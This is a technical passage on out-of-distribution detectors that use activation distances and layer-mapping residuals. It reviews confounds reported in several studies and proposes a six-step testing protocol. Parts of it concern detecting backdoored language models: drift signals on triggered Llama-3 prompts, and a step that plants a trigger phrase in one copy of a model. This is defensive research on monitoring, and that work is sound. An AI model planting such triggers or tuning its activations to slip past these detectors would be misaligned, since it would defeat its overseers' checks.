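Published OOD scores often follow some simple property of the input. The best-known case concerns generative models, which learn the distribution of their training images and can assign each new image a likelihood. These models can give unusual images higher likelihoods than normal ones. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.105, meaning that the detector scored a random house number as more normal than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 90% of the time. When the model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.980.

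The likely reason is image complexity. Images with plain backgrounds get high likelihoods whether or not they belong to the training distribution, and house numbers are plainer than photographs of animals and vehicles. Bomatter and colleagues measured complexity by each image's compressed PNG size. They found that complexity was strongly related to the likelihood and to two scores derived from it, even among CIFAR-10 test images, none of which are OOD.

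One of these scores, typicality, flags likelihoods that are unusually high or low. It raises the AUROC on house numbers to 0.790, but it also gives some of its highest scores to CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds. Another known correction subtracts the compressed size from the score, but it failed badly for models trained on photographs of faces. The score that Bomatter and colleagues propose reached 0.946 on house numbers and had no clear relationship with file size, though large areas of constant background caused some of its false alarms.

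None of these scores uses a layer mapping, but the same kind of confound could affect a score that does. The mapping's error may be larger for a photograph full of fine texture than for one of a clear sky. If so, and if the OOD images in a test have more fine texture than the ID images, the residual will separate them for that reason alone.

How the images are prepared can matter even more. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that reached an AUROC of 0.999 at telling CIFAR-10 from photographs of faces when its developers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones. When they shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502. Enlarging had blurred one collection, and the detector had apparently used the blur to tell the collections apart.

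### Ink color in skin images

Color can have a similar effect on distances between activations. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on unmarked photographs to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The OOD images contained ink marks or the colored charts that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though the lesions are reddish brown on average and red ink might be expected to be harder to detect because it resembles them more.

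(The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes of players in white shirts often fail to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.)

Of the 40 detectors in the study, the 17 that use hidden-layer activations, including the Mahalanobis distance, lost an average of 0.071 AUROC when the marks were not similar in color to lesions. The 13 that rely on the classifier's output or its last hidden layer lost an average of 0.015.

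Most of the larger figure comes from ink. Averaging the published results separately gives a loss of 0.121 for ink and 0.021 for charts. The ink result uses few images. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 with red ink alone, compared with 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. A significance test comparing red with green ink gave a very small p-value, but it measures variation between 25 trained classifiers and does not compensate for having only 22 images of each color.

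Two controlled experiments are more convincing. In the first, Anthony and colleagues changed only the color of the charts in the images. All 17 activation-based detectors did worse, by 0.037 on average, when the charts no longer resembled lesions. In the second, they added small squares to chest X-rays, in which the heart normally appears bright. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect. So the same square can be near the normal data or far from it, depending on what the classifier learned.

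Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to high-variance directions. In one layer of the skin classifier, the directions most sensitive to the color of the marks tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47). A change of color can therefore move the activations a long way but add little to the distance. Removing the five most color-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between colors for several detectors. But the builder needs images of marks in different colors to find these directions, which goes against the aim of working from normal data alone.

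The Mahalanobis score of a mapping residual could have the same weakness. If the mapping's errors on normal data vary a lot with color, the scaling will give little weight to a color-related error on an unusual input.

The result also depends on the layer. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most layers of the classifier, but at one layer in the supplement it was no easier. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer for one kind of mark was the worst for another. In their own comparison, they used the test results to choose the best layer for each kind of mark, so the published AUROCs are optimistic. When a mapping residual is compared with source distance, the baseline is likely to change with the source layer, and the mapping may look good only because distance works poorly at that layer.

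### Activation length

Any squared Mahalanobis distance is the product of a length and a factor for direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write it as

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 \cdot \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the input's deviation from the mean. They call the first factor size and the second stretch. With variances of 4 and 0.25 in two uncorrelated directions, the deviations (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same size, 4. Their stretch is 0.25 and 4, so their squared distances are 1 and 16. Among normal images, the two factors usually offset each other in part, because long deviations tend to have low stretch.

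The formula also applies to a mapping residual, with $\Sigma_r$ in place of $\Sigma$. If the score is high only because the residual is large, and the residual's size increases with the length of the activation vector, then a detector that measures that length would work as well.

Janiak and colleagues changed the influence of length directly. They divided each activation vector $z$ by a power of its own length before computing the distance:

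$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

The vector keeps its direction for any $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ it also keeps its length, and with $\beta = 1$ every vector has length 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 100 and 400 become vectors of length 10 and 20, so a fourfold difference in length shrinks to a twofold one.

The tests covered 12 image models, with ImageNet as in-distribution data and five other collections as out-of-distribution data. The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (lower is better) for a version of the distance measured from the nearest class mean.

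| Model | Original length | Length 1 | $\beta$ chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, with extra pretraining | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| CLIP, with extra fine-tuning | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| BEiTv2 | 40.2% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet only | 45.7% | 45.4% | 45.5% |
| Average of all 12 models | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

Setting every vector's length to 1 helps CLIP considerably but makes ViT-L worse. Length must therefore carry useful information in some models and mostly noise in others. A builder can check which applies to a given model by computing the source distance with and without this step.

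### When the Mahalanobis distance works well

In the same tests, the rate depended far more on the choice of model than on the treatment of length. With unmodified activations, it ranged from 25.3% to 45.7% across models, while the three averages were within two percentage points of each other. A more accurate classifier is not reliably a better detector. Janiak and colleagues found pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points without a matching difference in OOD detection.

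They also found that some models reached nearly their best result when the distance used only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One version of ViT did best when the detector used mainly the directions in which normal activations vary least, and MaRS also found a stronger signal in its residuals along those directions. An anomaly is easy to detect if it moves the activations along these low-variance directions, but hard to detect if it moves them only where normal data already vary widely, as ink color often does.

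Two properties of the normal data together predicted much of the difference between models. The first is the local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an image's nearest neighbors differ from it. The second is how steeply the variance within each class falls from one principal direction to the next. The distance tended to work better when the product of the two was lower.

Janiak and colleagues use this product to choose $\beta$ without OOD data. Within a single model, they pick the $\beta$ at the most pronounced turning point of the product's curve, rather than the one with the lowest product. This turning point is a maximum for most models and a minimum for a few. The rule works slightly better on average than setting every length to 1, but the relationship between models evidently does not carry over unchanged to different settings of one model.

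The distance also did poorly on EleutherAI's quirky models where the average activations of the two groups lay close together. By construction, it cannot detect an anomaly whose source activations stay near the center of the normal data, such as the input at (1, 1). This limitation is the best reason to fit a layer mapping.

### Detectors that agree on larger models

If large models place unusual inputs further from normal ones, other detectors may add little to a plain distance measure. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two detectors on 59 model-task pairs, 51 for images and 8 for text. Both detectors use activations from a model with fixed weights and need no labels.

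The first detector is a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance matrix for all normal inputs. The second, ReSCOPED, uses a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, trained on the normal activations. With this model, it estimates the slope and curvature of the log density at each input, then divides the squared length of the slope by the curvature. Inputs for which this ratio is rare among normal data get a high score.

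The table gives the AUROCs for two families of models. The image test uses 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and two collections of similar-looking images as OOD data. For text, CLINC150 again tests the detection of out-of-scope requests, and the SST test uses film-review sentences as ID data and text from other sources as OOD data.

| Model | Test | Mahalanobis distance | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
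| DINOv3, small | Images | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, base | Images | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3, large | Images | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | CLINC150 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CLINC150 | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-4B | CLINC150 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SST | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SST | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | SST | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On images, the gap between the detectors shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 and then to 0.005, and which detector does better also changes. On SST, the gap shrinks from 0.175 to 0.002. On CLINC150, there was hardly a gap at the start. With BERT, an older and weaker language model, ReSCOPED did better on CLINC150 and the Mahalanobis distance did much better on SST.

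Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. Their tests show a clear trend, but they cover only three sizes in each model family. Detectors with equal AUROCs could also miss different anomalies, in which case using both would still help. The Mahalanobis distance does not always work better with a larger model. On SST, it reached an AUROC of 0.965 with BERT, higher than with any of the Qwen3 models. For telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, its AUROC fell from 0.997 with the smallest DINOv3 to 0.983 with the largest.

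Shaheen and Mendelson's transition detector reached an AUROC of at most 0.836 on CLINC150, with a 9-billion-parameter model. The Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.856 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using only a text's average activations at a single layer. The models differ, and the exact test sets may too, but the figures suggest that this task did not require a learned relationship between layers.

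Barkley and colleagues did not test a mapping residual, and they leave open whether other families of detectors converge in the same way. A residual uses a second layer, so it could in principle keep its advantage over source distance in larger models. Still, an advantage on a small model is weak evidence of one on a large model.

### Adding distance to an error score

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) had already combined an error with a distance in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, because an autoencoder's error alone can miss unusual inputs. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros sometimes reproduced other digits more accurately than it did about half of the test zeros. They suggested that such digits lie far from the training examples but close to the surface on which the autoencoder reconstructs well. For the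 same reason, a layer mapping can have a low error on an input far from the training data.

Their remedy was to add the Mahalanobis distance $D$ of the compressed vector to the reconstruction error $\ell$:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{D(x)}{\sigma_D} + \frac{\ell(x)}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Dividing by the standard deviations $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_\ell$, measured on normal validation images, keeps either term from dominating the sum. The experiments used a separate autoencoder for each of the ten digits and treated the other nine as OOD. At the compressed size that worked best for the plain error, the sum raised the AUROC for eight digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. The sum also did worse for several digits when the compressed vector was very large, possibly because the covariance matrix was then hard to estimate.

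For a layer mapping, the joint distance $D^2(s,t)$ is the natural version of this sum and needs no extra weights. It can detect inputs that are far from normal data but well predicted, and inputs that are nearby but badly predicted, though its signal for the second kind is weaker than that of the residual alone. With 4,096 activations in each layer and Gaussian data, the residual's part of the score has a standard deviation of about 91 on normal inputs, and the joint score has one of 128. An anomaly that adds 300 to the residual's part therefore stands out by 3.3 standard deviations in that part but by only 2.3 in the joint score.

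A combined score is therefore reasonable for developers who expect both kinds of anomaly. But it provides no evidence that the mapping helps detection unless the developers also publish the AUROC of the source distance alone.

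## How to test a detector against both explanations

A limited literature search found no study that compares the mapping residual, drift and source distance on the same inputs. The closest is about image models. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, tested whether the error of a learned mapping between layers adds anything to a distance measured at the last layer. (The first two authors also led *Mysteries of the Deep*.)

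### The closest published comparisons

For each image, the detector finds the class whose average last-layer activations are nearest to the image's own, then subtracts that class's average activations at every layer. A small MLP predicts what remains at the next layer from what remains at the current one. The detector divides each squared error by its usual size on in-distribution images and adds the results over all layers.

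De la Jara and colleagues added this error to four distance scores, always with the same weight. They tested 38 image models on four collections of ID images, for 152 cases in total. The table gives the average fall, in percentage points, in FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%.

| Distance score | All OOD images | Near OOD | Far OOD | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
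| Mahalanobis, with every vector scaled to length 1 | 4.33 | 2.09 | 5.60 | 131 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, which corrects for distance from the overall mean | 8.67 | 5.66 | 10.43 | 142 |
| X-Mahalanobis, which combines several layers | 2.69 | 0.64 | 3.79 | 106 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 8.75 | 5.31 | 10.63 | 127 |

The gain is smallest for X-Mahalanobis, the only one of the four that already uses intermediate layers. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that X-Mahalanobis partly overlaps with the mapping's error. Some of the larger gains over last-layer distances could therefore come from distance at earlier layers, which would also explain why far-OOD images benefit most.

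A second experiment tested 12 of the models on two collections, for a total of 24 cases. Adding random noise to the Mahalanobis score made the results worse in every case, while adding the mapping's error lowered FPR95 by 3.40 points on average. When the researchers added Relative Mahalanobis first, adding the mapping's error lowered FPR95 by a further 2.71 points. In the reverse order, adding Relative Mahalanobis lowered it by a further 2.45 points. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the two scores are complementary.

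However, two noisy measurements of the same quantity would also each improve when combined with the other. Suppose each score equals an input's true distance plus independent normal noise with variance 1, and OOD inputs lie one unit farther out than ID inputs. Either score alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and their average has 0.84. The experiment shows that the mapping's error adds something useful to these last-layer distances, but not that the improvement comes from the relationship between layers, because it tests neither drift nor a distance at the source layer alone.

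Min and colleagues compared drift with 15 other signals, including the length of the activation vectors and the cosine between layers, on backdoored versions of Llama-3. Drift separated triggered prompts from clean ones best on average. None of the signals they name is the error of a fitted mapping.

The following six steps would make the missing comparison. They need a fitted mapping, a trusted set with some examples held out, and several OOD data sets.

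### Step 1: Measure the simple properties of every input

For each test input, compute these alongside the score of the mapping residual:

- centered drift
- source distance and target distance
- the length of the source and target activation vectors
- the number of tokens in a text, or the compressed file size of an image.

Drift and the two distances should use the same scaling and pooling as the residual, or a difference in AUROC may come from those steps. The comparison should include target distance because unusual target activations alone can produce a large residual.

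The ratio of target length to source length is also informative. *TAPIOCA* (2026) fits a linear mapping to each layer of a language model, separately for each data set, and measures how much the layer lengthens its input. A layer can adjust inputs close to the ID data slightly and lengthen far-OOD inputs much more, mostly along a few directions. A mapping fitted on normal data would probably leave a large residual on the far-OOD inputs, but the length ratio might detect them just as well.

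Vector length cannot replace the other measurements. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) compares natural activations with synthetic ones of the same length. The synthetic vectors first grow very quickly from layer to layer, then hardly at all, and then at close to the natural rate. Inputs whose vectors have the same length at the source layer can therefore have very different drift.

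A builder should publish the residual's AUROC next to the AUROC of every simple score, along with each simple score's correlation with the residual on trusted inputs.

### Step 2: Replace the mapping with controls

The next step keeps the detector's scaling, pooling and threshold rule, and changes only the function that makes the prediction.

| Control mapping | What its residual measures | What a better result from the real mapping shows |
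|---|---|---|
| Identity: the source activations plus the average drift | Centered drift | Learning the weights helped |
| Constant: the average target activations | How far the target lies from its average | Using the source activations helped |
| Shuffled: the same kind of mapping, fitted after pairing each source with another input's target | Deviation of the target, plus errors from fitting noise | Learning the real relationship between layers helped |

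With Mahalanobis scaling, the constant control's score equals the target distance. The identity control needs two layers with matching coordinates, as in a residual stream. The other two controls work for any pair of layers.

The shuffled control may seem to duplicate the constant one, since shuffling leaves no relationship to learn. With unlimited data, a linear mapping fitted on shuffled pairs would indeed predict the average target for every input. With $n$ examples, it also fits some noise. Let $t$ be one target activation, with average $\bar t$ and variance $\tau^2$ on the trusted set, and let $D(s)$ be the source distance. Averaged over many shuffles, the squared residual from a least-squares fit is about

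$$(t - \bar t)^2 + \frac{\tau^2 D^2(s)}{n}$$

The second term is the same estimation error that makes a real mapping's residual grow with source distance, but the shuffled mapping has learned nothing about the network. Far from the trusted set, this term can exceed the target's normal variance, so a shuffled mapping can be a good OOD detector. If its AUROC is close to the real mapping's, the test provides no evidence that the real mapping detects OOD inputs because of the relationship it learned.

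De la Jara and colleagues used shuffled pairs to check that their layers are related. Across eight models and two image collections, linear mappings fitted on true pairs explained between 30% and 77% of the variance in the next layer on held-out ID images, while mappings fitted on shuffled pairs explained none. This control tested prediction on ID images, not detection of OOD ones. In a residual stream, an unchanged copy of the source layer would probably also predict the next layer better than a shuffled mapping, so a builder needs the identity control as well.

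Each control mapping should use the same fitting procedure as the real one, including the same penalty and number of training steps. Several shuffles are better than one because the fitted noise varies between them.

### Step 3: Add the residual to a classifier that has the simple scores

Even if the residual beats each simple score separately, a combination of them may do better. To check this, fit one classifier that separates ID from OOD inputs using only the simple scores, and a second that also receives the residual's score $m$. With logistic regression, they are

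$$\operatorname{logit} p_1 = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(z_j), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p_2 = \beta_0' + \sum_j f_j'(z_j) + \gamma m$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the estimated probabilities that the input is OOD, and $z_j$ are the simple scores. The functions $f_j$ and $f_j'$ should allow curves. If the residual is proportional to the square of source distance, a classifier restricted to straight lines may improve when it receives the residual, only because it could not calculate the square itself.

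The test measures the difference between the two classifiers' AUROCs on inputs that neither has seen. A bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval for this difference. Each of about 1,000 rounds samples the test set with replacement to make a new one of the same size, then computes both AUROCs on it. The interval is the range of the middle 95% of the resulting differences. For text, each round should sample whole documents.

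Comparing the two classifiers on the same draws matters because it can narrow the confidence interval for the difference between them. Suppose their AUROCs are 0.90 and 0.91, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.018 to 0.038, which includes zero. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the interval would run from about 0.001 to 0.019, which excludes zero.

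This comparison tests whether the residual adds information to the simple scores, but it cannot test whether the residual adds information to the source activations. When the mapping receives the complete source activations, a flexible enough classifier could calculate both the target and the residual from them, so the residual can only make some of their information easier to use. De la Jara and colleagues similarly say of their own detector that a network with fixed weights cannot create information that its earlier layers lack.

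### The dataset-identity problem

Unlike the mapping, the classifiers in step 3 learn from OOD examples. If the OOD examples used for training and testing come from the same data set, a classifier may learn to recognize that data set. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this raises the published results of detectors that combine several scores.

Lee and Kang compared two protocols. In the within protocol, the detector learns from ID images and half of an OOD data set, and is tested on the other half. In the hold-out protocol, it learns from the same ID images and the other OOD data sets, and is tested on the same images as in the within protocol, which now come from a data set it has never seen. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC between the two protocols the inflation.

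The experiments covered 11 image classifiers with ImageNet as ID data and five OOD data sets, and six classifiers with CIFAR-100 as ID data and six OOD data sets. The baseline score is calculated from an image's distances to the class averages and has no constants to fit on OOD data. The table gives the AUROCs.

| What the linear detector receives | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
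|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline score) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 2 summary scores | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.813 | 0.793 |
| 4 summary scores | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.822 | 0.796 |
| 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| The full feature vector | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

With the full feature vector, the within protocol shows a gain of 0.098 on ImageNet, which falls to 0.025 on a new data set. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 0.137 becomes a loss of 0.061 on a new data set. Even using four summary scores inflates the AUROC by 0.012 and 0.025, which is as large as many of the improvements papers claim for new detectors.

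The number of fitted parameters explains little of this. When Lee and Kang trained networks with up to 540,000 parameters on the same 13 summary scores, the within AUROC kept rising but the hold-out AUROC hardly changed. It mattered more whether the input shows which classes an image resembles.

In one test, detectors received an image's distances to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, either in class order or sorted by size. Both versions contain the same numbers, but sorting hides which distance belongs to which class. The inflation was 0.083 in class order and 0.031 when sorted. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 in class order and 0.068 when sorted.

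A formula explains the result for linear detectors. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average of OOD data set $t$ and the ID average, in a space scaled by the covariance. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average difference for the other OOD data sets. The loss of separation on a new data set is

$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

measured in standard deviations. If all OOD data sets lie in the same direction from the ID data, $\cos\theta_t$ is 1 and nothing is lost. For the 13 summary scores, the average length was 1.61 and the average cosine 0.891, which gives a loss of about 0.18. For 13 random directions of the feature space, they were 0.55 and 0.403, which gives about 0.33. The summary scores move farther but lose less, because different OOD data sets move them in similar directions. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973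 with the measured losses on ImageNet.

Lee and Kang used only two sets of benchmarks and features from one layer, so the inflation for a mapping residual could differ. Still, their results suggest two precautions for step 3. The classifier should receive the residual as a single score, because the full residual vector may reveal the class or the data set. Each test should also use an OOD data set that was left out of fitting. Choosing one constant on a separate validation data set caused no measurable inflation in their tests, so a builder can probably tune one setting that way.

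The performance of a detector fitted only on normal data can also depend on where those data came from. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), two detectors of unusual events in surveillance video had AUROCs of about 0.70 when the normal footage came from the same data set as the test footage. With normal footage from another data set, both fell to about 0.50. One used nearest neighbors and the other a Mahalanobis distance, so changing the distance measure did not help. Repeating the comparison with a trusted set from a second source would show whether a layer mapping has a similar problem.

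### Step 4: Compare matched inputs

Matching compares ID and OOD inputs that have similar simple scores. Suppose a test set has 100 ID inputs, 80 near the trusted data at the source layer and 20 far from it, and 100 OOD inputs, 20 near and 80 far. One score flags 10% of all near inputs and 90% of all far ones. A second score has the same false alarms but flags 40% of near OOD inputs and 95% of far OOD inputs. The table shows how many inputs each score flags.

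| Score | Near ID (of 80) | Far ID (of 20) | Near OOD (of 20) | Far OOD (of 80) | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 18 | 2 | 72 | 26% | 74% |
| Second | 8 | 18 | 8 | 76 | 26% | 84% |

The first score detects 74% of OOD inputs with 26% false alarms, but only because more OOD inputs than ID inputs are far away. Among near inputs, it is equally likely to flag an OOD input and an ID one, and the same is true among far inputs.

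We can now match the groups by taking 20 inputs of each of the four kinds. The first score flags 20 of the 40 ID inputs and 20 of the 40 OOD inputs. The second flags 20 ID inputs and 27 OOD inputs, so it detects something besides distance. Most of the difference comes from near inputs, where the second score flags 40% of OOD inputs and 10% of ID inputs. Among far inputs, it flags 95% of OOD inputs and 90% of ID inputs.

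The original test set is too small to establish the details. The 95% confidence interval for the difference among near inputs runs from about 8 to 52 percentage points, and the interval for far inputs includes zero. A published test would need several hundred inputs in the smallest group.

Two groups are also too coarse, because far OOD inputs may lie much farther out than far ID inputs. Matching each OOD input with an ID input at nearly the same distance reduces this problem. With several simple scores, pairs that agree on all of them are hard to find, so the usual solution is to match on $p_1$, the first classifier's estimate in step 3, which combines the scores into one number. Every simple score should have an AUROC close to 0.5 on the matched inputs, and the matching has failed if, for example, source distance still reaches 0.65.

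Matching can also raise the AUROC. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, studied systems that draw a box around each object in a photograph. They used a Mahalanobis distance to find objects of unknown classes, but the distance also depended strongly on box size. With street scenes and everyday photographs from the PASCAL-VOC collection as ID data, comparing each box only with ID boxes of similar size, instead of with all ID boxes, raised the average AUROC from 0.742 to 0.918.

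A simplified example from the same paper explains the increase. ID objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones. In both sizes, the variance is 1 and OOD objects average 2 units farther away. When an ID and an OOD object are in boxes of the same size, the AUROC is 0.92. When the sizes differ, the distance depends mostly on box size, so the AUROC for these pairs averages 0.5. With equal numbers of small and large boxes, the overall AUROC is 0.71. A mapping residual that depends on text length could hide a real signal in the same way.

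As a check, Lee and colleagues also scored a box of the same size in each photograph that contained no detected object. The scores of these boxes should not separate ID from OOD photographs, so their AUROC should be about 0.5. It was 0.735 for one pair of collections, which means that the score partly reflected which collection a photograph came from. A similar check for text could be to score only a passage that is the same in ID and OOD prompts, such as a standard instruction at the start.

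### Step 5: Remove what the simple scores predict, using trusted data only

Matching discards inputs that have no partner. A regression can keep more of them. On held-out trusted inputs, fit a function $q$ that predicts the residual's score $m$ from the simple scores $z$, and then compute

$$e(x) = m(x) - q(z(x))$$

for each test input. The remainder $e$ shows whether the mapping predicts an input worse than its distance, drift and length would suggest. No OOD example takes part in the fit, so it cannot learn to recognize an OOD data set.

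Lee and colleagues corrected the distance score for box size. Within each group of similar boxes, they fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the box's area, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. Together, the grouping and this correction raised the average AUROC on PASCAL-VOC to 0.930.

A regression is unreliable outside the range of its data, where many OOD inputs lie. If the residual's score is exactly the square of source distance, a straight line fitted to trusted inputs falls far below the score at larger distances, as in the earlier example with $y = x^2$. Subtracting the line then leaves a remainder that detects distant inputs almost perfectly, even though the original score depends only on distance.

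The main result should therefore come from OOD inputs whose simple scores lie within the trusted range, and the builder should report what share of all OOD inputs these make up. If only 5% qualify, the test cannot support a claim about the other 95%. Using a curved function improves the fit within the range but does not make extrapolation more reliable.

De la Jara and colleagues also used a regression on ID data when they combined their two scores. With $S_0$ for the standardized distance score and $m$ for the standardized mapping error, the final score is

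$$S = S_0 + 0.3\,(m - aS_0 - b) = (1 - 0.3a)\,S_0 + 0.3\,m - 0.3b$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the regression. The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum of the two scores. The regression changes the weight of $S_0$, but it does not remove distance from the part that $m$ contributes on OOD images. To test what remains, a builder should publish the AUROC of $e$ alone.

### Step 6: Change the computation and leave the source alone

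The first five steps compare inputs that differ in many ways. An experiment can instead change the network's computation directly while keeping the source activations ordinary. A planted trigger is a convenient way to do this, because the experimenter knows which inputs should cause unusual computation.

The cleanest design uses two copies of the same model, with every layer up to and including the source layer frozen, and trains only the later layers. The first copy is trained to behave differently when a trigger phrase appears. The second is trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For any prompt, text length and source activations are then the same in both copies, and so are source distance and source length.

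Next, fit a separate mapping for each copy on the same trusted set, which must not contain the trigger. Express each residual score in standard deviations of that copy's trusted scores, and call it $m_1$ for the first copy and $m_2$ for the second. For a prompt $x$ and the same prompt with the trigger, $x^+$, the effect of the planted behavior is

$$\big[m_1(x^+) - m_1(x)\big] - \big[m_2(x^+) - m_2(x)\big]$$

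The second bracket measures how much the trigger's wording alone raises the score. If the score rises by 3.0 standard deviations in the first copy and by 2.2 in the second, only 0.8 comes from the planted behavior. The drift will usually change too, so repeating the calculation for centered drift shows whether the fitted mapping is more sensitive than centered drift.

The choice of source and target layers affects this test. Min and colleagues divided four language models into thirds and measured how well drift at a single layer separated triggered prompts from clean ones. Across models, the average AUROC ranged from 0.518 to 0.675 in the first third and from 0.821 to 0.955 in the last third. A source layer near the end of the first third and a late target layer would therefore cover most of the change in many cases. But for 3 of the 14 backdoors in Llama-3, the best single layer was in the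 first third. The backdoor training also changed all layers, so a trigger planted only in later layers could behave differently.

The trigger should use ordinary wording, such as the biography of a software engineer that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used. A strange tag would make both copies extrapolate and could hide a small effect. The "quirky" models could serve as a second test if the names in the trusted set vary. A detector that passes has detected a particular planted behavior, which may be easier to find than unusual computation that arises during ordinary training.

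### When a control removes too much

The main objection to steps 3 to 5 is that novelty may itself cause distance. A photograph of a butterfly lies far from photographs of cats and trucks because it shows a butterfly. If the residual is large for the same reason, controlling for distance removes part of a real signal, and a useful detector may appear worthless.

The objection also applies to drift. *TAPIOCA* proposes that unusual inputs move activations in directions that certain layers amplify. If so, novelty changes the source activations, the layers amplify that change, and the mapping fails to predict the result. Drift is then one of the steps by which novelty raises the residual, so holding drift constant removes a real effect of novelty, not an error in the test.

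Matching also changes how much different OOD inputs contribute to the result. In the worked example, only 20 of the 100 OOD inputs are near the trusted data, but a balanced comparison gives those 20 as much total weight as the 80 far ones. The detector's performance on the 20 near inputs may be a poor guide to its performance in use.

The reply is that the right control depends on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable test | What to hold equal |
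|---|---|---|
| The detector finds OOD inputs | AUROC and false alarms on unmatched inputs | Accidental differences between data sets, such as how someone resized the images |
| The residual adds something to simpler scores | Steps 2 to 5 | Drift, distances, vector lengths, and text length or image complexity |
| The detector finds unusual computation | Step 6 | Everything at the source layer |

The first score in the matching example succeeds at detecting OOD inputs, since it flags 74% of them and 26% of ID inputs. It can be used as a detector without controlling for distance. But source distance would work just as well without a mapping, so the result cannot justify fitting one.

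If spam is longer than ordinary messages in real use as well as in the test set, a spam filter can reasonably use length, and removing its effect would understate how well the filter works. But a claim that the network processes spam in an unusual way should still hold when the spam and ordinary messages are the same length. Differences in image resizing, by contrast, usually reflect only how researchers prepared the data.

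Controlling for source distance can also remove too little of its effect, because the measured distance is only an estimate. For example, a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean poorly describes a trusted set with several clusters. The residual may then improve the classifier in step 3 because it is a second, better estimate of distance, as in the example with two noisy scores. This explanation becomes less likely if the residual still improves the classifier when the test is repeated with a nearest-neighbor distance and with a separate mean for each class. If the improvement disappears with a better distance measure, it is not evidence about the relationship between layers.
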